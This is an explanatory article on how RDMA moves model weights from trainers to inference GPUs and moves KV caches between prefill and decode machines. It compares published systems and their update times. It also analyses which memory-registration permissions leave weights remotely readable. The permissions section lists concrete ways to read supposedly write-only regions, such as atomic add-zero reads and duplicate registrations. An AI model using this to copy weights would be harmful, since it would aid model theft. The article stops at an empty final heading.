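# RDMA Weight Synchronization and KV-Cache Transfer: How They Work and Who Can Read the Weights

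## What do these systems move, and what does RDMA allow?

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a computer's network card read or write another machine's memory without that machine's processor handling the data. High-performance computing has relied on it for years. Since 2025, companies that train and run large language models have increasingly used it for two jobs. In reinforcement learning, it carries updated weights from the GPUs that train a model to the GPUs that run it. In large inference services, it moves the intermediate state of a partly processed request from one machine to another.

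Leaving out the remote processor makes the transfer fast, but it also means that if a machine's memory is open to remote reading, its weights can be copied without any program on that machine taking part. The weights are most of what a person needs to run a model, so whoever copies them has effectively taken the model. Whether a system exposes its weights this way depends on which side starts each transfer and what permissions its software has set.

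### Weights, shards and replicas

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Each weight takes two bytes in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, and one byte in FP8, an 8-bit format common in inference. A model with one trillion parameters therefore occupies about 2 TB in BF16 and 1 TB in FP8. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is about this size. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds*, a post from the group behind the SGLang inference engine, reports that the model's FP8 version is about 1 TB.

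A common data-centre GPU, the H100, has 80 GB of memory, so software has to split such a model into shards, one for each GPU. Tensor parallelism divides the individual weight matrices, and each GPU computes its slice of every multiplication. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers, and each GPU passes its intermediate results to the next. Expert parallelism places different "experts" on different GPUs. Experts are the parallel sub-networks in the layers of a mixture-of-experts model, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Operators combine these methods. When LMSYS tested Kimi K2, training used 8-way tensor, 8-way pipeline and 32-way expert parallelism, while inference used 32-way tensor and 32-way expert parallelism.

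A replica is one complete running copy of the model. When a replica is spread over 32 GPUs, each GPU holds about 31 GB of weights, close to the 32 GB per GPU that LMSYS gives. One GPU's memory therefore holds only a fraction of the model, called a shard. A thief needs every shard but can take them from different replicas, and a large deployment runs many replicas.

Training shards and inference shards rarely match. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the RDMA library of the AI search company Perplexity, describes moving Kimi K2 from 256 training GPUs holding BF16 weights to 128 inference GPUs holding FP8 weights. Inference engines also merge some matrices that trainers keep separate. For example, SGLang stores three of the attention matrices as one. Besides copying bytes, a weight update therefore involves reassembling tensors, merging some of them, reducing their precision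 and resharding them.

### Trainers and inference workers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), the technical report of an open-source training system, divides this loop into three stages. Inference workers generate attempts, a process called the trainer uses the finished attempts to update the weights, and the system sends the new weights to the inference workers.

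The trainer and workers can take turns on the same GPUs, but this wastes hardware when attempts vary in length. An agent that calls tools over many turns may take far longer than others in the batch, leaving most GPUs waiting for the slowest attempt. Once that attempt finishes, the workers wait for the trainer. With separate pools of GPUs, the workers keep generating while the trainer uses whatever attempts have finished. RadixArk's Miles will not start a run in this asynchronous mode on shared GPUs.

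Because the trainer and the workers run on separate GPUs, new weights have to cross the network repeatedly. *QUEST* (2026), a training recipe for research agents, used 16 H100s for the trainer and 16 for the workers. The trainer made four small updates before each synchronization, and the run lasted 80 such rounds. RadixArk's larger demonstration run trained a 744-billion-parameter model on 64 GB300 GPUs. Its median step took 263 seconds, so a new copy of the weights went out about every four and a half minutes.

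When new weights arrive slowly, workers pause for longer to install them, and attempts that began under old weights lose value as the trainer moves ahead. Miles can discard attempts that fall too many versions behind. Licker and colleagues report that earlier frameworks took tens to hundreds of seconds to update trillion-parameter models. Network card bandwidth explains part of this delay. A current card carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second, so sending 1 TB through one card takes at least 20 seconds. Going much faster requires many cards sending different shards at once. RDMA suits this pattern because any two machines can exchange data without coordinating with the rest.

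### Prefill and decode

Inference services move a different kind of data, the KV cache. A model processes a request in two stages. Prefill reads the whole prompt and produces the first output token; decode produces the remaining tokens one at a time. During prefill, the model computes a key vector and a value vector for each token in each attention layer. It stores these vectors in the KV cache so that later steps don't have to recompute them.

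Prefill is limited by compute because it can process all prompt tokens in parallel, while decode is limited by memory because it works sequentially and repeatedly reads the KV cache (*Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators*, 2026). On a shared GPU, a long prefill also delays other users' decoding. Disaggregated inference runs the two stages on separate machines, so an operator can choose the size and hardware of each pool independently. The major open-source engines vLLM and SGLang both support it (Ou and Lentz, *Callo*, 2026), and *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) calls it the industry standard.

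The prefill machine must then deliver the cache to the decode machine before decoding can proceed. The size of the cache follows from the model's shape. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, and stores both a key and a value at two bytes per number:

32 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token.

A prompt of 2,048 tokens thus produces about 256 MB of KV cache, the figure *Not All Prefills Are Equal* gives for one transfer. Agents send far longer prompts. In a collection of 4,764 coding sessions cited by Ou and Lentz, the typical request carried about 62,000 tokens of context. That would come to roughly 8 GB even on this small model, although services avoid resending the parts they have already cached. *SmartGen* (2026), which proposes sending only selected parts of the cache, says that network bandwidth can easily become the bottleneck.

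Prefill and decode machines both run the model, so both already hold its weights. During a request, the KV cache, which is derived from the user's prompt, passes between them. Reading the cache would expose the conversation but not the model's weights.

### One transfer, step by step

*rdma4py* (Rice, 2026), a post on the PyTorch site introducing Python tools for RDMA, gives a complete small example in which one process writes 1,024 integers into the GPU memory of another. In the steps below, machine A starts the transfer and machine B holds the memory that A accesses.

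To **register** memory, a program on B passes a range of it to the network card and states what others may do with that range. NVIDIA's *Key Concepts* explains that registration pins the memory, so the operating system cannot swap it to disk, and gives the card a table for translating the program's addresses into physical ones. The card can then find the data by itself. The registered range is called a memory region and has two keys. B's own card uses the local key. The remote key, or rkey, is a number that another machine must present to reach the region.

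**Exchange of address and key.** B sends A the region's address and remote key over a control channel, an ordinary network service separate from the RDMA transfer. Rice uses PyTorch's standard broadcast function for this exchange. RDMA doesn't require a specific channel, so the channel's security depends on whoever builds the system.

**Connection.** Each side creates a queue pair, which consists of a send queue and a receive queue and serves roughly the same purpose as a socket in ordinary networking. A and B swap the identifiers of their queue pairs, again over the control channel, and configure the pairs to communicate with each other. Rice's code does this before registering memory, but either order works. Amazon's network card, the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), keeps no lasting connection, and each request names its destination instead.

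To read or write B's memory, A's program posts a request with a local address, the remote address, the remote key and the operation type. In a one-sided write, A's card takes data from A's memory and B's card places it in B's memory. In a one-sided read, A's card requests a range of B's memory and B's card sends back the contents. In both cases, B's card checks the key and the permissions, and B's processor runs no code.

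**Completion.** When an operation finishes, A's card adds an entry to a completion queue, which A's program polls. B's program ordinarily gets no notification. NVIDIA's *Available Communication Operations* describes reads as occurring "with no notification whatsoever to the remote host". A write can carry a small extra number, called an immediate value, which appears in B's completion queue. Both Rice's example and fabric-lib use this value to notify the receiver that its data has arrived. NVIDIA lists no equivalent for reads.

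| Step | Work for A's processor | Work for B's processor |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Registers its own buffer | Registers the region and sets its permissions |
| Exchange of address and key | Receives them | Sends them |
| Connection | Configures its queue pair | Configures its queue pair |
| Read or write | Posts the request | None |
| Completion | Polls for the result | None, unless A sent a write with an immediate value |

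RDMA also has a two-sided mode, send and receive, in which B's program must first provide a buffer for each message and A cannot choose where the data lands. With one-sided operations, B's software grants access once, during set-up, and the grant covers every later operation until the software withdraws the region or closes the connection. A program can also use a memory window to grant and revoke remote access to part of a region, with less overhead than registering the region again.

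### GPU memory

Weights in use sit in GPU memory, and without special support a transfer would have to copy them through the host's main memory first. GPUDirect RDMA avoids this copy by letting the network card exchange data with the GPU directly over PCI Express, the internal link that joins a computer's devices. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client* describes a driver module that gives the card direct read and write access to GPU memory. The steps above stay the same, except that the remote address now points into GPU memory. Rice reached 48.55 GB per second this way with a standard RDMA card, close to the hardware's limit, though on a single machine with several cards.

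Preparing GPU memory for such access is slow by comparison. Pinning can take up to milliseconds per operation, so NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026) advises programmers to leave memory pinned after a transfer, since the program will probably use it again. The delay grows with the amount of memory. LMSYS tried an early design that kept an extra copy of the weights on the training GPUs, and found that registering the copy took tens of seconds, longer than sending it. The final design keeps that copy in ordinary memory and registers it once. This matters for theft because a region tends to stay registered for as long as the process runs, even though the transfers themselves last seconds.

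### Permissions and the remotely readable copy

Remote reading and remote writing are separate permissions. Each has its own flag in the *ibv_reg_mr(3)* page of the Libibverbs Programmer's Manual, the reference for the standard Linux interface to RDMA cards. Remote write also requires local write, but it does not require remote read. **A region can therefore be writable from outside without being readable.** Rice's example code grants local write and remote write but not remote read, so the other process can fill the tensor but cannot read it back.

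The machine that starts a transfer needs even fewer permissions. Local reading is always on, so a card can send data from a memory region that grants no remote access. The minimum permissions therefore differ between a push, in which the holder of the weights writes them into the receiver's memory, and a pull, in which the receiver reads them from the holder's memory.

| | Holder of the weights | Receiver |
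|---|---|---|
| Push (one-sided write) | No remote permission | Local write and remote write |
| Pull (one-sided read) | Remote read | Local write |

Connected transports add a second check. Each queue pair has its own list of allowed incoming operations, described in the Libibverbs Programmer's Manual's *ibv_modify_qp(3)*, and a read succeeds only if both the queue pair and the region permit it. The two must also belong to the same protection domain, a grouping that stops a connection from reaching regions set up for another purpose. The queue-pair list does not apply to EFA's connectionless transport, so access there depends more on the region's own flags.

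A region that looks write-only may still be readable, for three reasons. First, programs can register the same memory several times, each time with its own key and permissions, so memory that is unreadable through one registration may be readable through another. Second, atomic operations, which have a separate permission flag, change a value in remote memory and return the old one, so a machine that repeatedly adds zero can read a region eight bytes at a time. Reading a 32 GB shard this way would take four billion operations, which is clumsy but possible. Third, the card may accept operations that a library doesn't offer. For example, fabric-lib has no read operation because its developers judged the latency of reads unsuitable, but that alone would not stop a connected machine running other software from reading a region whose flags allowed it.

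A remotely readable copy is a set of weights in memory that software has registered for remote reading. A connected machine with the address and key can fetch the weights without involving the processor of the machine that holds them. Each registered region usually covers one GPU's shard, so fetching a full copy means reading every region of a replica, at up to 50 GB per second per network card.

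Other copies are readable only by their own host. Their memory may be unregistered, registered for sending, or open to remote writes but not reads. To take such a copy by RDMA, an intruder has to run code on the host or get the host's own software to send the weights out. Write-only permission prevents other machines on the network from silently reading the weights, but a machine with that permission can still corrupt them. An intruder who controls the host can also read the memory locally or register it again with wider permissions. A push can work without a remotely readable copy at either end, whereas a pull needs at least one while it runs.

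## How does a trainer write new weights into inference GPUs?

The older method is to broadcast the weights. According to LMSYS, the open-source frameworks Miles, slime and veRL have all sent new weights with NCCL, NVIDIA's library of collective operations. In a collective operation, every process in a fixed group makes the same call at the same time, on data of matching shape. This works well for training, where all the GPUs do the same work in step, but less well for a weight update, because only the trainers hold the new data and each inference GPU needs a different part of it.

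### What slows the broadcast down

Each process in an NCCL group has a number called its rank and normally controls one GPU. In the usual arrangement, as Licker and colleagues describe it, the trainers gather the full weights on rank 0, which broadcasts them to the inference GPUs. All the data leaves through rank 0's network card while the other trainers' cards sit idle. Miles spreads the load a little by having a head rank in each pipeline stage gather and broadcast that stage's layers. In LMSYS's test on Kimi K2, still only 8 of the 256 training GPUs sent weights.

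A broadcast also sends every receiver the same data, so each inference GPU receives whole tensors, keeps its own slice and discards the rest. LMSYS calculates that for a model consisting only of experts, with 32-way expert parallelism, each GPU receives 32 times the data it keeps.

Fixed membership also means that one worker that starts late delays the whole group, and that adding a worker requires rebuilding the group. Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, rebuilt its weight transfer partly to remove these fixed groups, which had made it hard to add workers or recover from failures.

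Network bandwidth is not always the main bottleneck. *LlamaRL* (2025), which describes a training framework from Meta, cites a measurement of 111 seconds for updating a 70-billion-parameter model in OpenRLHF, an open-source framework. In BF16 that model is 140 GB, which a single 400-gigabit network card could send in about three seconds. The paper attributes the delay to reloading weights on the inference side and extrapolates to more than 900 seconds for a 405-billion-parameter model. Faster updates therefore require attention to how tensors are converted and loaded, as well as the route they take.

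### LlamaRL's direct transfer

Meta's method, distributed direct memory access (DDMA), was an early form of direct transfer. It has no central sender. Each GPU handles only its assigned shards, and data moves from training GPU memory to inference GPU memory without passing through host memory. The data travels over NVLink (NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs) within a machine and over InfiniBand (a type of network that supports RDMA) between machines. The trainer and the inference side can split the model differently.

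The paper reports a delay of about 2 seconds for several terabytes of weights on thousands of GPUs. The largest model trained in the paper is smaller, with 405 billion parameters that take up about 0.8 TB in BF16.

### fabric-lib's static schedule

Licker and colleagues also have every training GPU write directly to the inference GPUs that need its data. A controller script plans the transfers once, at start-up. It collects a description of every parameter, including its name, shape, number format and sharding, from all the training and inference GPUs. It then computes a static schedule of which training GPU sends which parameter to which inference GPU, and in what order, and gives this schedule to all the training GPUs.

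At each training step the controller signals the training GPUs to begin. The transfer of each tensor then has four stages:

1. If the trainer has moved the weight to host memory to save space, it copies the weight back to the GPU.
2. The trainer prepares the parameter. Training here uses fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), a PyTorch method that splits each parameter across a group of GPUs, so the group first reconstructs the full tensor. The GPU then merges matrices and reduces the precision where the inference engine needs it.
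3. The network card writes the finished data into the inference GPU's memory with a one-sided write.
4. The training GPUs wait for each other at a barrier, a point that none may pass until all have reached it. Its messages travel over ordinary Ethernet.

The barrier is necessary because different kinds of parameters, such as expert and non-expert weights, are split across different groups of GPUs. The software works through these groupings one after another and transfers the parameters within each grouping in parallel. The stages overlap for different tensors, so the GPU can reconstruct one tensor while the network card writes the previous one. Reconstructed tensors take up GPU memory, so the software starts a new task only when the unfinished tasks are using less than a set amount of memory.

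Because the writes are one-sided, the inference nodes are not notified of the transfer. This reduces coordination, but a worker can compute a token with some old layers and some new ones unless a separate signal pauses generation.

For the Kimi K2 update from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs, Licker and colleagues report a headline time of 1.3 seconds. A profile of one training GPU gives 1,233 milliseconds:

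| Work on one training GPU | Time (ms) | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights from host to GPU | 184 | 487 |
| Reconstructing full tensors | 518 | 974 |
| Merging matrices | 18 | 487 |
| Reducing precision | 88 | 647 |
| Submitting RDMA writes | 26 | 1,144 |
| Waiting for other ranks | 357 | – |
| Remainder, including RDMA time not hidden by other work | 42 | – |
| Total | 1,233 | |

The writes take much longer than 42 milliseconds. Each inference GPU has to receive about 31 GB, which takes at least 0.6 seconds at the 50 GB per second that each GPU's network cards provide. Most of that time doesn't lengthen the update, because the cards transfer data while the GPUs prepare other tensors. The 42 milliseconds includes only the writes still running when there is no other work left to overlap with them, plus a few other remaining items.

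Reconstruction and waiting account for 71% of the total, so a faster network would barely shorten this update. The training logs are consistent with this, since updates of Qwen3-235B, which is less than a quarter the size of Kimi K2, and of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 took a similar 1.2 to 2 seconds.

Licker and colleagues claim in their introduction that their weight transfer is over 100 times faster than existing frameworks, but in their evaluation they claim only an order of magnitude, against published times of 10 to 100 seconds. The smaller claim is safer, though it still compares results from different groups' clusters.

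### Writing from a copy in host memory

LMSYS wanted a method that would work with every open model SGLang supports. SGLang contains a lot of model-specific code for merging, slicing and quantizing tensors, and a trainer that writes finished weights into SGLang's memory has to reproduce that code's results exactly. LMSYS avoided rewriting the code by running it on the trainer's side. Each training process keeps a copy of one inference GPU's shard in host memory, using SGLang's layout. LMSYS calls this copy an engine replica, although it holds only one shard. The trainer loads new tensors into the copy through SGLang's standard loading function, then writes the finished data to the inference GPU through the Mooncake Transfer Engine, an open-source RDMA library.

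For Kimi K2, the copy takes 32 GB per training GPU, or 256 GB on an eight-GPU machine. In exchange, the inference GPUs need no spare buffer, and each receives only the data it will keep.

At start-up, the trainer queries each SGLang engine to find out how it has divided the model and where its weights sit in registered memory. SGLang already had this registration information for a feature that loads weights from a running remote instance. The trainer then assigns target inference GPUs to source training GPUs in rotation. In LMSYS's example, training has four pipeline stages over 32 GPUs, and two SGLang engines have 16 GPUs each. Every inference GPU needs data from every stage, so the 8 training GPUs in each stage must supply all 32 inference GPUs. Training GPU 0 gets targets 0 and 8, along with targets 16 and 24, which hold the same shards in the second engine.

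For each update, the trainer pauses the engines, then gathers the weights in buckets, which are batches of tensors small enough to fit in a limited buffer. It loads each bucket into the host copy and sends a tensor once all its parts have arrived. For example, it can send SGLang's merged attention matrix only after loading the query, key and value parts, which may come in different buckets. To save memory, the trainer uses one host copy for several targets. It fills the copy with the slice for target 0, sends that, and refills the same memory for target 8. Only the last of these sends can run in the background while the trainers gather the next bucket. When all the data has arrived, the engines do any processing that requires a GPU, such as some kinds of quantization, record the new version number and resume.

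LMSYS timed both methods on machines with eight H100s each, starting when the call to pause the engines returned and stopping at the call to resume generation:

| Model | Parameters | NCCL broadcast (s) | Direct writes (s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-9B | 9B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.98× |
| Moonlight-16B | 16B | 1.48 | 1.07 | 1.38× |
| GLM-4.7-9B-Flash | 30B | 2.51 | 4.23 | 0.59× |
| Qwen3-30B | 30B | 2.67 | 2.16 | 1.24× |
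| GLM-4.5-Air | 106B | 5.00 | 2.64 | 1.90× |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 10.75 | 3.16 | 3.40× |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 58.30 | 8.48 | 6.88× |
| Kimi K2 | 1T | 53.28 | 7.23 | 7.37× |

Kimi K2's update time fell from 53.3 to 7.2 seconds. The 9-billion-parameter model updated no faster, and one 30-billion-parameter model took 69% longer. LMSYS attributes the slowdown to the overhead of loading tensors into the host copy. With little expert parallelism, a broadcast sends less unneeded data, so direct writes save less.

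### Direct sends through NCCL

A trainer can also avoid the central sender without using one-sided writes. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Poolside, a company that builds coding models, does this. Its trainers send weights to every GPU in the inference fleet with NCCL's point-to-point operations, in which one side calls send and the other calls receive. GPUDirect RDMA still carries the data from GPU to GPU without passing through host memory or remote storage. However, both sides must take part, and Licker and colleagues point out that NCCL's fixed membership also applies to point-to-point calls.

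Poolside used two to three times as many inference GPUs as training GPUs and sent new weights after every second optimizer step. Training continues during the transfer. On the inference GPUs, an update blocks any generation step in progress, so no step mixes two versions of the weights. The update also clears the KV cache, because cached vectors computed with old weights would otherwise affect later tokens.

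The larger Laguna model has 225.8 billion parameters, or about 450 GB in BF16, the format Poolside kept on both the trainer and inference sides for the release runs. Poolside gives no transfer time in its account of the system, but it reports that attempts never reached its staleness limit of 10 optimizer steps. The transfer was therefore at least fast enough for Poolside's own runs, though this is little basis for comparing it with the other systems.

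### WeightBridge and the cost of many replicas

Direct sending has a weakness that grows with the number of replicas. In LMSYS's mapping example, training GPU 0 sends each of its shards twice, once to each engine, and every further engine would add another send. Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), in *WeightBridge*, a paper from Meta and Harvard, measured the effect. They kept one training machine and added inference machines, each with a full copy of Qwen3-30B. The time that Miles lost to direct writes grew almost in proportion to the number of replicas. The broadcast time stayed fairly stable, because NCCL lets receivers pass data on to one another. (Jiang and colleagues had to patch the broadcast first, since the original slowed sharply beyond eight inference machines.)

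Their library, WeightBridge, combines relaying between receivers with the selective sending of the direct methods. The trainers together send only one copy of the model, however many replicas exist. Each update then has three stages:

- Each inference GPU receives a distinct slice from the trainers.
- Inference machines exchange slices over RDMA until each machine has one copy of everything its GPUs need.
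- The GPUs within each machine share these slices over NVLink.

For example, if four inference GPUs on two machines each need the whole model, the trainers first send each GPU a different quarter. Each GPU then exchanges copies of its quarter with its counterpart on the other machine, and the GPUs within each machine copy the remaining parts from each other.

To plan the transfer, WeightBridge needs to know which element of each training tensor corresponds to which element on the inference side. Some earlier systems, such as Ant Group's Awex, rely on hand-written rules for each model and engine. Jiang and colleagues warn that such rules can fail silently when an engine changes how it loads a model. WeightBridge instead treats the engine's loading function as a black box. It numbers every element of a checkpoint, loads the numbers as if they were weights, and checks where each one ends up.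 The full numbers would need at least four times the memory of 16-bit weights, so WeightBridge loads them a few bits at a time and stores only the boundaries between copied blocks.

The transfer also runs in rounds, because an inference GPU running a trillion-parameter model in BF16 has less than 5 GB free for buffers. In each round, the trainers pack the data for each receiver into one block, the network cards write the blocks into the receivers' buffers, and the receiving GPUs unpack them into the model's parameters. The RDMA writes therefore go to a staging buffer, whereas with fabric-lib and SGLang they go directly into the weights.

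Jiang and colleagues compare their results with a lower limit on the time any such transfer could take:

T_min = max(M / B_T, M_v / B_v)

Here M is the size of the model, and B_T is the trainers' combined outgoing bandwidth. M_v is the amount of data that inference machine v needs, and B_v is its incoming bandwidth. The slowest machine sets the limit. Each machine in the test cluster has 400 GB per second of network bandwidth, so the limit for the 61.1 GB Qwen3-30B is 0.15 seconds. WeightBridge took 0.18 seconds from the first GPU stopping to the last one resuming, compared with 3.57 seconds for the Miles broadcast.

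The Kimi K2 results are reported only as ratios, but the formula gives an estimate in seconds. The model is 2.05 TB in BF16 and each inference replica covers four machines, so each machine needs about 0.51 TB, for a minimum transfer time of about 1.3 seconds. WeightBridge took 2.12 times that minimum, or about 2.7 seconds.

Their main measure is the average time that a GPU stands idle during an update. On this measure they tested WeightBridge against both of Miles's methods, on four of the models that LMSYS had used and with the same numbers of machines. Dividing one of their ratios by the other also gives an independent check on LMSYS's speedups:

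| Model | WeightBridge vs broadcast | WeightBridge vs direct writes | Direct writes vs broadcast, from these ratios | Direct writes vs broadcast, LMSYS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight-16B | 25.1× | 42.0× | 0.60× | 1.38× |
| Qwen3-30B | 26.1× | 21.0× | 1.24× | 1.24× |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.4× | 9.1× | 3.2× | 3.40× |
| Kimi K2 | 16.6× | 5.4× | 3.1× | 7.37× |

The two groups' results agree closely on the middle two models. On the smallest model, LMSYS found direct writes faster than the broadcast, while Jiang and colleagues found them slower. Both groups found direct writes faster on Kimi K2, but the speedup Jiang and colleagues measured was less than half as large. Part of that gap may come from precision, since Jiang and colleagues sent BF16 weights, which doubled the data. LMSYS's seven-fold speedup is therefore best treated as a result for one set-up. The 42-fold figure in Jiang and colleagues'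 abstract also comes from a single case, the smallest model, on which direct writes did worst.

WeightBridge can also stage weights in host memory so that training or generation continues during the transfer. On this cluster, staging on both sides raised average idle time with Qwen3-30B from 138 milliseconds to 609 milliseconds, because the extra copies between host and GPU took more time than the overlap saved. The WeightBridge paper predicts that staging will help where the network between the two sides is slower.

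WeightBridge requires the trainer and inference GPUs to use the same number format, so it cannot yet convert weights from BF16 to FP8 as fabric-lib and SGLang do. It is also limited to planning for a fixed set of workers.

### Why the published times are not like for like

Four of these sources report seconds for models of roughly a trillion parameters or a terabyte:

| Source | Weights delivered | GPUs, training to inference | Time | What the time covers |
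|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaRL | "Several terabytes" | Thousands in total | About 2 s | Delay of a weight update |
| Licker and colleagues | Kimi K2 in FP8, about 1 TB | 256 to 128 | 1.2–1.3 s | Transfer as profiled on one training GPU |
| LMSYS | Kimi K2 in FP8, about 1 TB | 256 to 256 | 7.2 s | Engines paused until the call to resume |
| Jiang and colleagues | Kimi K2 in BF16, 2.05 TB | 256 to 256 | About 2.7 s (calculated) | First GPU stopping until last GPU resuming |

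The reported times cover different work. Licker and colleagues measure the trainer's work, whereas LMSYS also counts the processing that the engines do after the data arrives. The amount of data also differs. FP8 halves the bytes per replica, and LMSYS's 256 inference GPUs hold eight replicas of Kimi K2, compared with four in the fabric-lib test if each replica there spans 32 GPUs. vLLM (2026) reports 7.53 seconds for Kimi K2 with a newer transfer engine, which is close to LMSYS's result, but that test sent BF16 weights from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs.

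The formula from the WeightBridge paper allows a fairer comparison because it adjusts for model size and bandwidth. It gives a minimum time of about 0.6 seconds for fabric-lib's test, so fabric-lib and WeightBridge each took roughly twice their minimum, even though one time is about double the other. If LMSYS's cards also ran at 400 gigabits per second, its method took about eleven times its minimum. The comparison is still rough because fabric-lib also had to reduce the precision of the weights, and nobody has published a test comparing the two on the same cluster. Jiang and colleagues expect fabric-lib to slow down as the number of replicas grows, but they infer this from its design.

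These differences matter more when the weights change often. Jiang and colleagues saw GPUs stall on weight transfer for up to 27% of the running time in one production workload. RadixArk's run had a median step of 263 seconds. If generation had to stop for each update in a run like that, replacing a 53-second transfer with a 7-second one would save time equal to about 17% of a step, while going from 7 seconds to 1.3 would save only about 2% more.

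## How do inference workers read new weights from trainers?

In the systems described so far, the training side sends the weights. In two systems published in August 2026, the inference workers pull the weights from the trainers instead. One is a weight-transfer engine inside vLLM, and the other is part of prime-rl, Prime Intellect's training framework, which also uses vLLM for inference. Both rely on NIXL (NVIDIA Inference Xfer Library), a point-to-point transfer library that can use RDMA and other transports.

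### Why pull?

The receiver already has code that fits weights to its own memory layout. Developers usually publish open models as named tensors in the format of Hugging Face, a model-hosting site. vLLM and SGLang have loading code that treats these tensors differently from model to model. In many models, for example, several query heads share one key-value head. If eight GPUs split a layer with four key-value heads, each GPU keeps a different eighth of the query matrix, but pairs of GPUs keep identical parts of the key and value matrices. Meta's Llama 4 stores a layer's experts in one large tensor, which the loader transposes and splits before it selects the experts for each worker. A trainer that computed the slices itself would need separate rules for all these cases.

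Engineers also want training to survive failures. Many reinforcement learning frameworks manage their processes with Ray, a system for running Python programs across many machines. According to Ray's documentation, a network error or machine failure during an NCCL operation makes Ray destroy the whole group and kill its processes. The same failure during a NIXL transfer raises an exception in the task that needed the data. NIXL has no fixed group to rebuild when a worker returns.

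Neither benefit requires a pull. fabric-lib also writes without a fixed group, and a worker can send its list of slices to a trainer, which then pushes them. vLLM's developers chose pulls for a more practical reason: they built on Ray Direct Transport (RDT), a Ray feature that moves tensors directly between GPUs, and RDT uses NIXL only for pulls. Ray's developers still label RDT as alpha software.

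### Recording what the loader does

Before the first update, the workers need the trainers' ownership metadata, which lists each parameter's name, number format and full shape, and the trainer ranks that hold it. In the August version, the trainer ranks exchange this information at start-up and rank 0 sends the combined list to the workers. In more recent vLLM code, every trainer rank declares the same complete list, so the ranks no longer need the exchange.

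Each worker then does a dry run with a "recording tensor", which has a real weight's shape and number format but contains no data. The worker passes this tensor through vLLM's ordinary loading code. The tensor records every slice, transpose and reshape the loader applies, then the source and destination when the loader copies the result into a model parameter. The finished list is the worker's sharding plan, which it reuses for every update.

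Because the plan comes from the loader, nobody has to write slicing rules for each model. WeightBridge's numbered elements also make such rules unnecessary. vLLM's method fails if a loader inspects the values of the weights, since the recording tensor has none. This failure happens at start-up, so it cannot silently corrupt a later update.

The worker also chooses which trainer to read each parameter from. When several trainers hold the same parameter, the workers spread their requests among them. Workers with the same position in different replicas need identical slices, so they all use the same trainer, which saves memory on that trainer. Finally, the workers and trainers allocate their transfer buffers and register them with NIXL.

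### One update in vLLM

The trainers go through the model one weight group at a time. A weight group is one transformer block, meaning an attention layer and the expert or other feed-forward layers that follow it. For each group:

1. The trainers reconstruct the tensors that tensor parallelism had split.
2. Each worker asks the relevant trainer for its next batch of slices.
3. The trainer applies the worker's recorded operations to the reconstructed tensors and packs the results into its registered buffer.
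4. The worker reads the packed slices into its own registered buffer over RDMA.
5. A background thread on the worker copies the slices out of the buffer, and vLLM quantizes or rearranges them as needed and updates the live weights.
6. After its last slice, each worker signals the trainers it used. A trainer drops the group's tensors once every worker has signalled.

Only the read in step 4 is one-sided. The trainer's software still has to prepare every batch, so the trainer takes part in the update even when workers pull the weights.

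The slices travel in BF16 even when the workers run the model in FP8. This transfers twice as much data as fabric-lib, which reduces precision before sending, but it lets vLLM support its many quantization methods without reproducing them on the trainer.

vLLM measured the engine on Qwen3-235B with two training machines and two inference machines, each with eight H100s. The times include gathering the weights on the trainers and exclude the slower first update. The baseline was the NCCL broadcast in SkyRL, an open-source reinforcement learning framework.

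| Version | Time (s) | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| NCCL broadcast | 64.72 | – |
| First pull version | 25.02 | Workers read only their slices, from many trainers |
| Local gathering | 5.61 | Trainers stopped gathering experts and stopped gathering across pipeline stages |
| Overlapped stages | 3.49 | Gathering, packing, reading and loading ran at the same time |

The first pull version still reconstructed every parameter on every training GPU. Qwen3-235B's checkpoint has about 37,000 tensors, most of them small parts of individual experts, so the trainers ran thousands of tiny collective operations. In the second version, workers read each expert from a trainer that already held it. This removed 19 of the remaining 25 seconds without changing how the network cards moved the data. Avoiding the reconstruction also saves memory in larger models such as Kimi K2, where one full expert layer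 takes about 30 GB in BF16.

The final version was 18.5 times faster than the broadcast, but the broadcast was unusually slow. LMSYS measured 10.75 seconds for a broadcast of the same model in Miles, and 3.16 seconds for direct writes. These figures suggest that much of the 18.5-fold gain came from the slow baseline. They don't show whether pushing or pulling is faster, because the two groups used different clusters and software.

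### Kimi K2 on 48 machines

The NIXL team ran the larger test, which updated Kimi K2 in 7.53 seconds. Four replicas received a total of 7.9 TB from 32 training machines, or 1,049 GB per second. Each replica ran on four machines with eight H100s apiece.

vLLM compares this with two limits. Each replica has to receive about 2 TB, and its four machines can together receive 1,600 GB per second, which gives a minimum of 1.25 seconds. The engine can't approach this figure because it handles the trainer's eight pipeline stages one after another. vLLM's reloading code allocates a separate GPU buffer for each layer, and receiving layers from several stages at once could exhaust the memory.

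Each stage holds about 0.25 TB and must supply all four replicas, so its four machines send 1 TB. At 1,600 GB per second this takes 0.625 seconds, so eight stages in sequence take 5 seconds. The measured time was about 1.5 times this limit and six times the first. While one stage sends, the other 28 training machines have no weights to send, so most of the possible improvement would come from having the stages send in parallel.

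### When a worker fails

vLLM's developers tested recovery by training Qwen3-32B to write database queries, with four inference replicas. They killed an inference engine at step 20 and again at step 40. Each time, the router sent requests to the remaining engines and the trainers supplied weights only to those. They restarted the failed engine a few steps later, and it received the current weights at the next update. Training continued throughout, and convergence was unaffected.

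This is good evidence that replicas can leave and rejoin between updates. It is weaker evidence about failures during an update, when a trainer may be waiting for a release signal from a dead worker. vLLM's *Weight Transfer* documentation warns of a related problem. If an update call fails, the model stays partly reloaded while the server's health check still reports success, so ordinary monitoring would not reveal the problem. An operator must repeat the full update before the engine generates any more text.

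### prime-rl reads by address

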